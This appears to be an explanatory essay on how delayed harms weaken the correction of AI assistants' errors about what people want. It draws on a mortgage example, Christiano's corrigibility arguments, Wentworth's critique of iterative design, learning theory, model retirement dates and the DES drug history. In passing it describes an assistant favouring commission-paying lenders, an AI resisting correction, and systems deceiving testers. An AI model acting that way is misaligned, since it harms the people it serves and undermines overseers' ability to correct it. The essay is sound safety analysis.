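# Delayed harms and slow feedback in correcting AI assistants

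## How AI assistants infer what people want, and why their errors are thought fixable

AI assistants are computer systems that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. Early ones mostly produced text for people to read, but current ones also write and run code, compare products, fill in forms and make purchases. An assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, a term used in law and economics for anyone who has another party act for them. A delegated choice is a decision that the principal leaves to the assistant or makes by following its advice.

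People who delegate a choice may learn only much later whether it was a good one. Some drugs cause harm only after years of use, and a savings plan can look sound until its owner needs the money. Much of the thinking about AI assistant safety relies on people noticing mistakes and correcting the system. This works when a mistake is obvious at once, as when an assistant drafts a letter in the wrong tone, but it is much less clear how useful the ability to correct is when the evidence arrives years after the choice.

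### A mortgage chosen on a wrong guess

People state only part of what they want. Someone who asks for "a good mortgage" has not said whether that means low payments this month, a low cost over ten years, or a loan that is easy to leave. The assistant infers the rest from the wording of the request, earlier conversations, and patterns it learned in training. Part of that training uses ratings that people gave to answers immediately.

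Suppose a borrower makes that request, and the assistant infers that the borrower wants the lowest monthly payment. It picks a mortgage with an interest rate fixed for five years and a charge for repaying the loan within that time. The borrower would have paid somewhat more each month to be free to move house, but never said so. Three years later a job comes up in another city. The borrower sells the house, repays the remaining 200,000 pounds, and pays a 3% charge of 6,000 pounds.

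Lower payments over 36 months had already offset some of the 6,000-pound charge. On money alone, a loan without the charge would have been better only if it cost less than about 167 pounds extra a month (6,000 divided by 36, ignoring interest). But the borrower also cared about being free to move, and the assistant gave that no weight. A mistake about what the principal wants or cares about is a value-inference error.

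Researchers model this inference formally as an assistance game. The assistant does not know the person's reward function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how much the person values it. It assigns a probability to each candidate function, revises the probabilities as the person speaks and acts, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. It has a reason to ask questions, since a better estimate leads to better choices, but questions also bother the person. If *p* is the probability that the assistant has misread the person on some point, *L* the loss that would follow, and *c* the bother of one question, then asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, assuming the answer settles the matter.

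If a misreading would lose the borrower 6,000 pounds and has a 5% chance of happening, a clarifying question is worth 300 pounds, and few borrowers would resent being asked. The weak point is the assistant's estimate of *p*, the chance of a misreading. If it puts *p* at one in ten thousand, it values the same question at sixty pence and doesn't ask. So an assistant can misread a person and also misjudge how likely it is to have done so, and the second mistake stops it from asking the question that would usually protect against the first.

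### Trying to help and getting it wrong

The same 6,000-pound cost could have had other causes. The assistant might have mistaken the loan for one without an early-repayment charge. Or it might have pursued something other than the borrower's wishes, for instance because its developer had trained it to favour lenders that pay commission. In this example, the assistant has the right facts about the loan and is trying to serve the borrower, and its only error is about what the borrower minds.

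Better data about loans would correct the ignorant assistant, but it would make the commission-seeking assistant more effective at seeking commission. It would not help the assistant in the example, which lacks knowledge of a person rather than of loans.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then at the Alignment Research Center, distinguished these cases in 2018. He defined an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He later called this "intent alignment", and in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, he gave the same definition and called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. His model is a human assistant who tries hard but still makes mistakes. By his definition, the mortgage assistant is aligned, and so is an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its principal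 likes them, when the principal prefers oranges.

Christiano excluded errors about preferences from his definition of alignment because he thought they were much less urgent and expected them to need quite different techniques. Those who agreed with him argued that a system trying to help will make mistakes, but that these are much less likely to end in human extinction than the plans of a system working against people. That is a plausible way to rank research problems, but it does not show that the mistakes do little harm to the people they affect. When challenged, Christiano retreated a little. He wrote that he should not have used a definition to rank research, and that it was not obvious to him that alignment deserved priority over the problems he had left out.

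The objectors also made a more specific argument that matters for any harm that comes late: whether an action is reversible depends on what the person values. The defenders of the ranking expected a well-motivated AI to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people better. The mortgage looks reversible because the borrower may repay it at any time for a fee, but it is nearly irreversible for someone who has to move for work and has no savings to cover the fee. An assistant that misunderstands a person's wishes will therefore sometimes misjudge which mistakes it can safely make.

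Christiano admitted that it is also unclear what "trying" in the definition means for a machine-learning system. He thought it a mistake to equate the system's aim with whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive success and humans do not generally aim at that. If a system infers wishes from behaviour using a poor model of how people behave, and its picture of the borrower ends up wrong throughout, one observer may call it a helper with bad information and another may say it is pursuing something else. The mortgage case is clear enough, because the system misjudged only one preference, about moving house, and can still be called a helper with bad information.

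### Corrigibility and the basin of attraction

The main reason one might tolerate such errors predates the 2018 definition. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) wrote that he would like to build an AI that would help him find out whether he had built it right and correct his mistakes, keep him informed, help him clarify his own preferences, and leave him in effective control. He used "corrigible" in the broadest sense he could, while other researchers had often used it for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off-switch.

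He claims that corrigibility needs only rough knowledge of people. Predicting that someone wants a robot to stop when they press the off button, or does not want it to lie to them, takes far less than a full account of their values. The AI he has in mind acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. It turns off because the overseer wants it off. He contrasts this with an AI that has its own estimate of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to realising them. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the AI has a reason to resist correction, and it and the overseer become adversaries.

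An AI with a distorted copy of its overseer's values would normally build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible AI prefers to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, because even a rough model of the overseer is enough to predict that the overseer would want the model to improve. Christiano calls the result a broad basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, because different starting points lead to the same end, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Developers would then not need to match human values exactly, only closely enough to start within the basin.

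Christiano warned that the essay was rambling and the picture simplified. The argument mostly applies to situations like those the system met in training, and he set aside how reliable the system's predictions are elsewhere. He also answered an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky feared that a system that seems corrigible while it is weaker than humans might develop extreme behaviour once it is smarter, and he wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how a system reasons, rather than to be a rule that a smarter system could reinterpret, but neither had a test that would settle the disagreement.

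In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano said he had once thought that an AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had come to think that if a system respects short-term preferences well enough, people keep the ability to "course correct down the line". In his view, the system mostly needs to understand what people mean by correcting it, remaining in control and remaining informed.

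This is a strong argument about how people can keep control of AI systems, but a choice that one person delegates is a harder test of it. If a borrower complained, a corrigible mortgage assistant would explain what it had inferred, accept the correction and choose differently next time, but the borrower would still have lost the 6,000 pounds. Corrigibility helps correct the assistant but doesn't repair the harm. *Corrigibility* also doesn't discuss mistakes that take years to show. The AI it describes welcomes correction at any time, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

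### The correctability argument in five premises

The claim that value-inference errors are tolerable as long as the principal can notice and correct them may go by the name of the correctability argument. For it to protect a person in the borrower's position, five things have to be true:

1. The harm becomes visible to someone.
2. It becomes visible before the assistant makes many more choices of the same kind.
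3. Someone can trace the harm to the choice, and the choice to the misreading.
4. Someone can undo the damage or make it good.
5. The principal's later judgment is a fair standard for the choice.

How many of these premises must hold depends on the stakes. An error that costs five pounds is tolerable even if nobody ever finds it. For larger errors, the mortgage example shows where each premise can fail.

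Premise 1 holds for the borrower who moves, since the lender's closing statement shows the exact charge. A second borrower with the same loan and wishes might look up the charge, turn down the job and stay. This borrower loses what they cared about most, but no statement records the loss because they pay no charge.

Premise 2 depends on how many people the assistant serves. If it arranges 1,000 such loans a month, it will have arranged 36,000 by the time the person who took the first loan moves three years later. Some of the others will move sooner, but a handful of complaints in the first year is easy to blame on bad luck.

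Tracing the harm (premise 3) means connecting the 6,000 pounds to the loan, which is easy, and the loan to the assistant's misreading of the borrower, which is harder. The closing statement would look the same whether the assistant had wrong facts, favoured certain lenders or misjudged the borrower. Telling these apart requires a record of what the assistant inferred three years earlier.

On premise 4, 6,000 pounds would restore the borrower who moved, if anyone is willing to pay it, but there is no obvious sum that would do the same for the borrower who gave up the job.

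Premise 5 is the most doubtful. Perhaps the borrower really did care most about the monthly payment on the day of signing, and began to value freedom only when the job appeared. In that case the assistant understood the borrower correctly, and the borrower who complains three years later is blaming it for a change in their own preferences. The opposite can also happen, when a person settles into an outcome they would earlier have rejected and reports no harm at all. Christiano described a similar problem to Filan when discussing humanity's long-run values in a world where machines do much of the thinking. He said that a society that goes down a bad path will, almost by construction, be happy with where it ends up, and that nobody outside it can point out the error and let it try again.

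### When trial and error runs slowly

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the most direct case against relying on correction. He observes that people develop most technology by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. If that loop works for AI, he reasons, humanity probably survives, so the cases worth studying are those in which it breaks. Two of these were already widely discussed: a sudden jump in ability that leaves no second try, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its testers. Wentworth adds several that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

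In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers let the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. This can happen without malice if the reward goes to whoever makes problems less visible. In another example, a man asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works. It never occurs to him to ask whether the design would make a bomb, though the AI would have told him if he had.

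The generator story fits the mortgage closely, but the mortgage case is worse because the assistant's error also makes the error harder to notice. An assistant that is trying to help volunteers information the principal hasn't asked for if it predicts that the principal would care. The mortgage assistant predicted that the borrower did not care about moving, so it had no reason to mention the early-repayment charge prominently. The same misreading led it to choose the loan and kept the warning out of the borrower's sight, without any deceit. This is a stronger reason to doubt premise 1 than anything in the dashboard story, because it applies to an assistant with good intentions and an honest developer.

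Wentworth also argues that the loop is bad at fixing problems that appear only on long timescales. His historical example is lead in petrol, whose harms no laboratory test of reasonable length would have shown. His general claim is hard to dispute, and it contradicts premise 2 for a whole class of harms.

His last argument is about what people want, and he supports it with a long quotation from Christiano. Christiano says trial and error is powerful for any goal that is easy to measure over a short period, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws a similar contrast between raising a person's reported satisfaction and helping them live a good life. So although he trusted people to correct course, he also described a class of goals for which repeated attempts do not show what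 the right course is. These positions are compatible, because people can keep the power to change course without knowing which course to choose. But anyone who cites Christiano's trust in course correction to excuse value-inference errors also has to address this limit, because those errors are mistakes about what the right course is.

Readers of the essay replied that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing, when fields differ by degree in how quick and how good their feedback is and in how many tries they get. People can also restate a problem that seems to rule out trial and error so that it allows more. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and called this the central reason to value interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Another reader applied the point about degree to training on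 human ratings, arguing that it partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so one has to measure the balance. A third observed that societies have evolved decent solutions to some of these problems through scattered trial and error over long periods.

The reply about degree seems right, but the mortgage is an odd case. Its feedback is slow but very good, because the borrower gets a written statement of the exact charge and the reason for it. However, someone who takes a new loan every five years will choose perhaps half a dozen in a lifetime, which is too few to learn much from. The assistant is better placed because it serves thousands of borrowers. If somebody collects the regrets of those who moved early, the assistant could use them to foresee problems for those who have not moved yet. These regrets are good evidence that early-repayment charges hurt people who move, but weaker evidence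 about whether this borrower wants to be free to move, which is what the assistant got wrong.

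## The delay between a choice and its correction

Someone has to collect reports of regret from borrowers who moved early, and the assistant keeps arranging loans in the meantime. Premise 2 of the correctability argument requires the harm to show before many more such loans follow. Whether it does depends on how often the assistant arranges them and on feedback latency, the whole time from a choice to a correction based on its outcome.

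### Four stages of feedback latency

Four delays add up to the latency:

latency = onset + recognition + attribution + response delay

Onset is the time from the choice until the harm starts. Recognition is the time from then until somebody notices something is wrong. Attribution is the time it takes to trace the harm to the choice, and the choice to the misreading behind it. Response delay is the time from then until the assistant's behavior changes.

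For the borrower who moves house after three years, onset takes 36 months. Suppose the borrower complains one month later. The company that runs the assistant then needs three months to connect a batch of such complaints to how the assistant interprets requests for a "good" loan, and two more months to change it. The latency is 42 months, and people can shorten only the last six.

A borrower can choose a loan that commits them for two years instead of five, so they find out earlier whether it suits them. An early measurement that predicts a choice's later outcome could also let people start to recognize a bad choice before it causes harm.

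Noticing the harm depends on the borrower and on anyone who sends them paperwork. The assistant can help by asking once a year whether the borrower's plans have changed. Tracing the harm to the assistant is awkward because the lender knows who paid the charge, while the assistant's operator knows what the assistant inferred, if it kept a record.

The developer or operator is responsible for response delay, and engineers have made the most measurable progress on it. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that look up documents before they answer. It defines "correction lag" as the time from feedback until the system consistently gives corrected answers to related questions. Retraining a model on corrections takes time. The paper's alternative stores each correction in a searchable memory and shows the relevant ones to the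 model when a similar question arrives, so the correction takes effect immediately.

With the same underlying model throughout, stored corrections raised the average score on three question-answering benchmarks by 9.7 points, to 62.3. Two methods that retrained the model gained 4.8 and 4.6 points, and cutting their training short to save time made them much less accurate. But the stored corrections included correct answers. When the researchers corrupted the answers in three quarters of them, the score on one benchmark fell to 37.2, only slightly above the 36.2 the system scored before receiving any corrections. A late complaint about a mortgage is more like a corrupted correction, since it rarely contains the right answer. Even an instant response would shorten the 42 months by only two.

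### Other reasons for slow feedback

Evidence of a bad choice arrives slowly for several reasons, one of which is that the harm itself starts late. The borrower's harm is delayed in this strict sense, because at month 12 the borrower is already at risk but has not yet lost anything.

Some damage starts immediately but nobody notices. Suppose an assistant renews a household's insurance and includes cover for a boiler that the landlord already insures. The household overpays by eight pounds a month from the first bill. If nobody reads a bill for three years, the feedback is as slow as in the mortgage case, but a check on the first day would have found the error.

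Other harms build up from many small ones. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider another explanation. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. They contrast it with an identifiable incident, such as a leak of private information, which investigators can still examine even though its consequences may come late. When harm accumulates, there may be no single bad reply to examine, and correcting any one reply would change little, so somebody has to look at the whole sequence.

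The person affected may be badly placed to notice a delayed harm. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) sort emotional harms from AI systems by whether they take a single exchange, many exchanges or prolonged use to develop. They argue that the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm, because emotional responses that a system has gradually reshaped may feel like the person's own. This argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often such reshaping happens. Where it does happen, the person might never recognize the harm unless somebody else notices it.

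A person may also never see a better option. An assistant might shortlist five jobs and leave out a sixth that its principal would have preferred to all of them. The principal takes one of the five and is fairly content. No later harm reveals the omission, so waiting doesn't help. The only useful time to look for the sixth job is when the assistant draws up the list, for instance by asking a second adviser for a separate list.

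An organisation that assumes all slow feedback comes from harms that appear late will wait when it could be checking. The insurance error needs an audit now, and the job shortlist needs a second search before the choice, because waiting 36 months would not make either problem easier to find.

### How many people the delay exposes

For harms that do start late, a simple formula gives the number of people who have received a bad choice by the time a correction takes effect:

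people exposed = erroneous choices per month × latency in months

Suppose the mortgage assistant arranges 10,000 loans a month and misreads 2% of the borrowers, or 200 a month. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each misread borrower moves house and pays the charge exactly 36 months after taking the loan. If the other three stages take six months in total, the latency is 42 months and 200 × 42 = 8,400 people are exposed.

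Most of the borrowers have not yet lost anything. Only those from the first six months have reached month 36, so 200 × 6 = 1,200 people have paid the charge. The other 7,200 hold the same unsuitable loan but have not yet moved.

| Time to recognise, attribute and respond | Latency | Exposed | Already harmed | Not yet harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42 months | 8,400 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 1 month | 37 months | 7,400 | 200 | 7,200 |

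Faster work cuts by five sixths the number already harmed, but it cuts the number exposed by only about an eighth. The last column stays the same because it depends only on onset (200 × 36).

So premise 2 fails for this loan by a wide margin, however well the operator works. A long onset does give the operator time to warn people. Fixing the assistant protects future borrowers but does nothing by itself for the 7,200. If nobody contacts them, 200 of them pay the charge each month for another three years. The total harmed is then 8,400, including the 7,200 who pay after the correction.

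Sparing these borrowers takes two further steps. First, the operator has to reach them, which is easy only if it recorded what the assistant inferred about each borrower. Otherwise, it would have to write to all 360,000 people who took loans in those 36 months to find the one in fifty whom the assistant misread. Second, the borrowers have to be able to revise the choice, which is hard with a mortgage because leaving the loan early triggers the charge they want to avoid. A warning would help them save for the charge or put off a move until the fixed period ends, but it wouldn't restore the freedom they wanted. Someone with an unsuitable subscription could cancel it. For drugs and some other products, sparing people also depends on persistence, meaning how long the harm continues after its cause stops.

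Whether the operator can reach people also affects how it should spend its effort. Halving the misreading rate to 1%, with the latency still at 42 months, would leave 4,200 people exposed, 600 of them already harmed. Cutting the last three stages to one month instead would leave 7,400 exposed, 200 of them already harmed. If the operator can reach everyone and their choices are easy to undo, faster correction is better because fewer people have already been harmed. If it can reach nobody, prevention is much better because everyone exposed is eventually harmed.

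The least realistic assumption is that harm always begins after 36 months. If moves were spread evenly over the five years of the fixed rate, the number of people harmed after *t* months would be 200 × *t*² / 120, or 15 after three months and 240 after a year. An operator that noticed the problem at month 12 and took six months to fix it would have exposed 3,600 people and harmed 540. The charges paid by early movers are therefore a warning for everyone else, although 15 charges among 30,000 loans are easy to miss. Borrowers who knowingly accepted the charge will also be paying it, and the operator has to tell them apart from those who regret the loan. A savings plan that fails only at retirement produces hardly any early cases.

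### A principal with a single choice

All these figures describe a population, and its later members benefit from what happened to the earlier ones. A borrower who took the loan in the first month gains nothing if the operator recognises the problem in one month instead of six, because they have already paid by the time recognition starts.

For one person who takes a loan every five years, or one sixtieth of a choice per month, the formula gives 0.7 loans over a latency of 42 months. The outcome of one loan arrives before the borrower has to choose the next, so by this measure slow feedback hardly interferes with the person's own learning. But the next loan is a different choice, made at another age and another interest rate, and learning from the first loan doesn't recover its charge.

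Someone who makes a choice only once is protected only if another person with similar wishes made the same choice earlier, and if the assistant is corrected before their own harm begins. This works tolerably for a common mortgage, but badly for a firm choosing where to build its only factory or a family deciding whether to move abroad for a sick parent, because few others have faced quite the same choice.

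### Learning theory with delayed feedback

The exposure formula assumes that the assistant repeats its error until one correction ends it. Mathematicians who study online learning, in which a program makes a sequence of choices and improves as results come in, have a more general account of how delay worsens a program's choices. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) was motivated by web advertising, where a program must choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked.

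Regret measures the learner's performance. After *n* choices, regret is the total reward that the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the total reward that the learner earned. A good learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The important measure of delay is the number of outstanding outcomes, which are past choices whose results the learner has not yet seen. *G* is the largest value this number reaches. If every result takes 42 steps to arrive, *G* is 42.

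In a stochastic setting, each outcome is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. Here delay adds a fixed amount to the regret:

expected regret ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × E[*G*ᵢ]

The sum runs over the available options. Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is on average than the best option, and E[*G*ᵢ] is the expected value of the largest number of results outstanding for that option at any one time. The method behind the bound keeps a queue of results for each option. An ordinary learner, designed for immediate feedback, draws from these queues as if each result had just come in. This works because, if the world doesn't change, a three-year-old result is as informative as a new one.

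In the mortgage example, let each step be a month, and suppose the operator can have the assistant either guess what borrowers want or first ask whether they might move. If guessing misreads 200 more borrowers a month than asking, then Δ is 200 and the extra regret is at most 200 × 42 = 8,400 misread borrowers, the same as the number exposed. This limit doesn't grow with time. Over ten years and 1.2 million loans it is 0.7% of borrowers, and over fifty years it is a much smaller share. A developer could reasonably accept that, although it would mean misreading up to 8,400 particular people.

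The adversarial setting makes no assumption about how outcomes arise, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible sequence. Nobody needs to be hostile. Interest rates move, borrowers' circumstances shift, and lenders rewrite their charges. Here delay multiplies the regret:

expected regret ≤ (E[*G*] + 1) × *f*( *n* / (E[*G*] + 1) )

The function *f* is the bound on regret without delay, and it typically grows as the square root of the number of choices. The whole expression then grows as the square root of *n* × (E[*G*] + 1), so a delay of 42 months multiplies the bound by √43, or about 6.6. The bound is larger because the method runs 43 copies of the learner in rotation, and each copy waits for the result of its last choice before choosing again. Over ten years, each copy makes about three choices.

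Joulani and colleagues believed that delay multiplies regret in this setting, but they had no proof that a better method couldn't avoid this. Such proofs existed only for cases with full information, in which the learner eventually finds out how every option would have done. Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich gave one in 2002 for a fixed delay. Their worst case, in this example, is a world that changes only once every 43 steps, so the learner sees each outcome just after the conditions that produced it have ended.

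*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) reaches a similar result for problems in which each episode consists of several linked decisions and the costs can change arbitrarily. With full information, its bound on regret grows roughly as √(*K* + *D*), where *K* is the number of episodes and *D* is the sum of all the delays. If every delay is 42 episodes, the bound is larger than it would be without delay by the same factor of 6.6. When the learner sees only the results of its own choices, as a mortgage assistant does, the paper's general bound grows as (*K* + *D*) to the power of two thirds, and the factor is about 12. All of these figures are upper limits on how badly a well-designed learner can do, not forecasts.

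A real mortgage assistant falls somewhere between the two settings. People's reasons for moving house change slowly, so old regrets about being unable to move stay useful for years. Interest rates and loan terms change much faster, so a lesson about one lender's charge may be useless by the time the assistant learns it.

The theorems also assume away some of the hardest parts of the problem. They assume each result comes with a timestamp linking it to the choice that caused it, so attribution takes no effort. The bounds depend mainly on the average delay, and a few very late results do little damage. But if many results never arrive, as when a job is left off a shortlist, the average delay may not be finite.

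The stochastic result also requires the length of the delay to be independent of the outcome. Mortgages don't meet this condition. A loan with an early repayment charge can prove bad as soon as the borrower moves, while the advantage of a loan without one shows only if the borrower wants to leave. Early evidence may therefore be skewed for both kinds of loan.

### Models that retire before the harm arrives

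The theory also assumes that the learner is still there when the result comes in, but current AI assistants often aren't. Developers replace the underlying model, the trained system that produces the answers, and publish the dates on which old versions stop working. The table below gives some of these dates, from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list for developers. The first date is the one in the model's name or, for Google's models, the release date.

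| Model | Dated | Shutdown date | Time in service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months | Google |
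| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 months | Google |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | OpenAI |

Most of these models last between 12 and 16 months. Anthropic promises only about a year of service for models released in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, launched on 22 September 2026 and will stay in service until at least 22 September 2027. Some older models lasted longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which has a fuller list, gives a June 2023 version of GPT-4 a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, after 40 months. That is still two months shorter than the latency in the mortgage example.

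These dates apply to developers who build products on the models. The models in ChatGPT can change faster. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after the date in the model's name.

If a loan takes 36 months to cause harm, a model with a service life of 16 months will be out of use before the harm from its first choices appears. If Claude Haiku 3, the longest-serving model in the table, had picked the mortgage in March 2024, the charge would fall due in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic shut the model down. When a correction arrives at month 42, an assistant whose model changes every 14 months is about to start using its fourth model.

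Complaints that come quickly can influence decisions about retiring a model. OpenAI (2026) explained that, after withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it restored the model because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work to a newer one. Those users knew at once what they had lost, but people whose harm is still two years away have nothing to complain about when a model is retired, and they may not know which model advised them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explained that when GPT-6 arrived, anyone who had selected "Latest" moved to it, while people who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model.

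### What a correction means after the model has gone

Correcting a model is pointless once nobody uses it, and its past mistakes can be hard to investigate. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it could in principle examine an old error. An outside investigator who wants to know why the assistant misread a borrower three years ago has only whatever records the operator kept.

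A correction therefore has to be stored somewhere that outlasts the model. Fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own examples, is a poor way to do this because, as OpenAI warns, fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model. OpenAI is also withdrawing some of the tools that customers used to store and test corrections. Its reusable prompts and its platform for running evaluations (stored tests of whether a system behaves as intended) are due to shut down on 30 November 2026. Customers can move their prompts and tests elsewhere, but only if someone remembers what each one was for.

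Corrections stored outside the model have a better chance of still working after the model is replaced. Bang and colleagues tested corrections of this type, but they used the same model throughout, so their comparison doesn't show whether the corrections would work with a new one. A simple rule in the product may be more robust, such as requiring the assistant to ask whether the borrower might move before it recommends any loan with an early-repayment charge.

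It is uncertain whether a successor would repeat the error without such a rule, and direct evidence is scarce. The answer depends partly on why the first model went wrong. If the borrower's request left out the wish to be free to move, a more capable model lacks the same information, and will do better only if it asks or has a better sense of what borrowers tend to leave unsaid. If the old model drew a careless conclusion from a clear enough request, a better model may well get it right. Developers may also carry over part of the cause by training the new model on ratings given immediately after each answer, which don't reflect a charge that falls due three years later.

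An error can also be passed on outside the model. Many assistants store what they infer about a person, and Li and colleagues point out that a mistaken assumption can persist in this memory in the same way as a useful preference. A new model that reads "wants the lowest monthly payment" in its notes has little evidence that the note is wrong. OpenAI has also moved older chats to newer models, and warns that the answers may differ when people continue them. That is some evidence that new models don't simply copy their predecessors, but it doesn't show whether they infer a person's wishes better.

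The harm takes 36 months to appear, but the misreading happens in the first conversation. So once an operator knows what the old model got wrong, it can give the original requests to the current model and see within minutes whether that model also assumes the borrower only cares about the monthly payment. For this test, the operator needs the requests, a record of which model handled each one, and some knowledge of what the borrowers wanted.

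That check can also mislead. Suppose a new model replaces the old one at month 14 and happens not to make the mistake. By then the old model has made it with 2,800 borrowers (14 months × 200 a month). At month 42, 1,200 of them have paid the charge and complaints have reached the operator. The operator tests its current model and finds nothing wrong. If it then closes the case, it never writes to the other 1,600, who still have the loan.

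## Tracing a late harm to its cause: the record of drug side effects

An operator that closes a case too early has at least received complaints and traced them to a misreading. Both steps are hard when the harm appears years later, and medicine has the longest record of attempting them. Drug side effects are therefore a good test of premises 1 and 3 of the correctability argument, that the harm becomes visible to someone and that someone can trace it to its cause.

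### A rare cancer in the daughters of patients

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, first made in 1938. Doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. Four trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked, but doctors kept prescribing it, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. An estimated 2 to 4 million American women took it during pregnancy.

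Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston treated seven young women for clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. The hospital had no earlier record of vaginal cancer in any woman under 50. Arthur Herbst, one of the doctors, recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that none of them had heard of this tumour in young people. One patient mentioned that her mother had taken DES while pregnant. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, this led the doctors to ask the other patients whether their mothers had too.

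Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the suspicion with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere. For each patient they found four women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her. Then they interviewed all 40 mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages.

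Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had. So in seven of the eight groups of five mothers, only the patient's mother had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one mother who took it would be the patient's one time in five, and the chance of that in all seven groups would be one in 78,125.

Doctors prescribed DES to women who had bled during pregnancy or had miscarried before, so the researchers also had to consider whether either problem had itself caused the cancer. But some of the 32 other mothers had the same problems without taking DES, and these problems were less strongly linked to the cancer than DES was. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against the use of DES in pregnancy the same year.

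The daughters fell ill between the ages of 15 and 22, so most of the delay came before the illness began. Recognizing the harm and tracing it to its cause took about five years from the first Boston case, and the response took months. Even an instant response to the first case would have come too late for nearly everyone exposed.

Some critics remained unconvinced because the interviewers or the mothers' memories might have skewed the answers, and because nobody had yet found a case by following a group of exposed daughters forward in time. Hoover, Hyer and colleagues (2011), in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, had documents showing who was exposed and studied more daughters. They found four cases among 4,652 exposed daughters, where national rates predicted 0.102. An exposed daughter's risk was about one in 1,000. At that rate, a study that followed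 1,000 exposed daughters would have a 37% chance of finding no cases, so the lack of cases in earlier studies was weak evidence against the link.

### The commoner harms that nobody noticed

The cancer was the least common of the harms that Hoover and colleagues linked to DES. By age 45, 33.3% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. Among women who gave birth, 53.3% of the exposed had at least one premature delivery, compared with 17.8% of the unexposed. In every 1,000 exposed daughters, the drug probably caused one case of the cancer and about 178 cases of infertility.

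Doctors discovered the link between DES and harm to the daughters of women who took it through a rare cancer rather than the much more frequent infertility, because infertility is common anyway. A doctor treating one infertile woman in 1968 had no reason to ask about a pill her mother took in 1943. Researchers looked for reproductive problems in the daughters only after the cancer gave them a reason to. If DES had caused infertility and premature births but no cancer, the link might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

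Once researchers knew where to look, they could check the more common harms thoroughly. Women reported most of these outcomes themselves, so knowing about their exposure might have influenced their answers, but the increase in risk was similar for problems that arose before they learned of it. Risks were generally higher among daughters with a tissue change that doctors associate with larger and earlier doses. Hoover and colleagues also drew on a clinical trial from the early 1950s that had tested whether DES helped in pregnancy and found no benefit. Researchers went back to its records in 1975 and enrolled 338 exposed daughters and 298 unexposed ones. Because the participants' names had been kept, the trial provided a comparison group for harms nobody had planned to study.

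### Rofecoxib and a common disease

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than older drugs. It raised the rate of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis.

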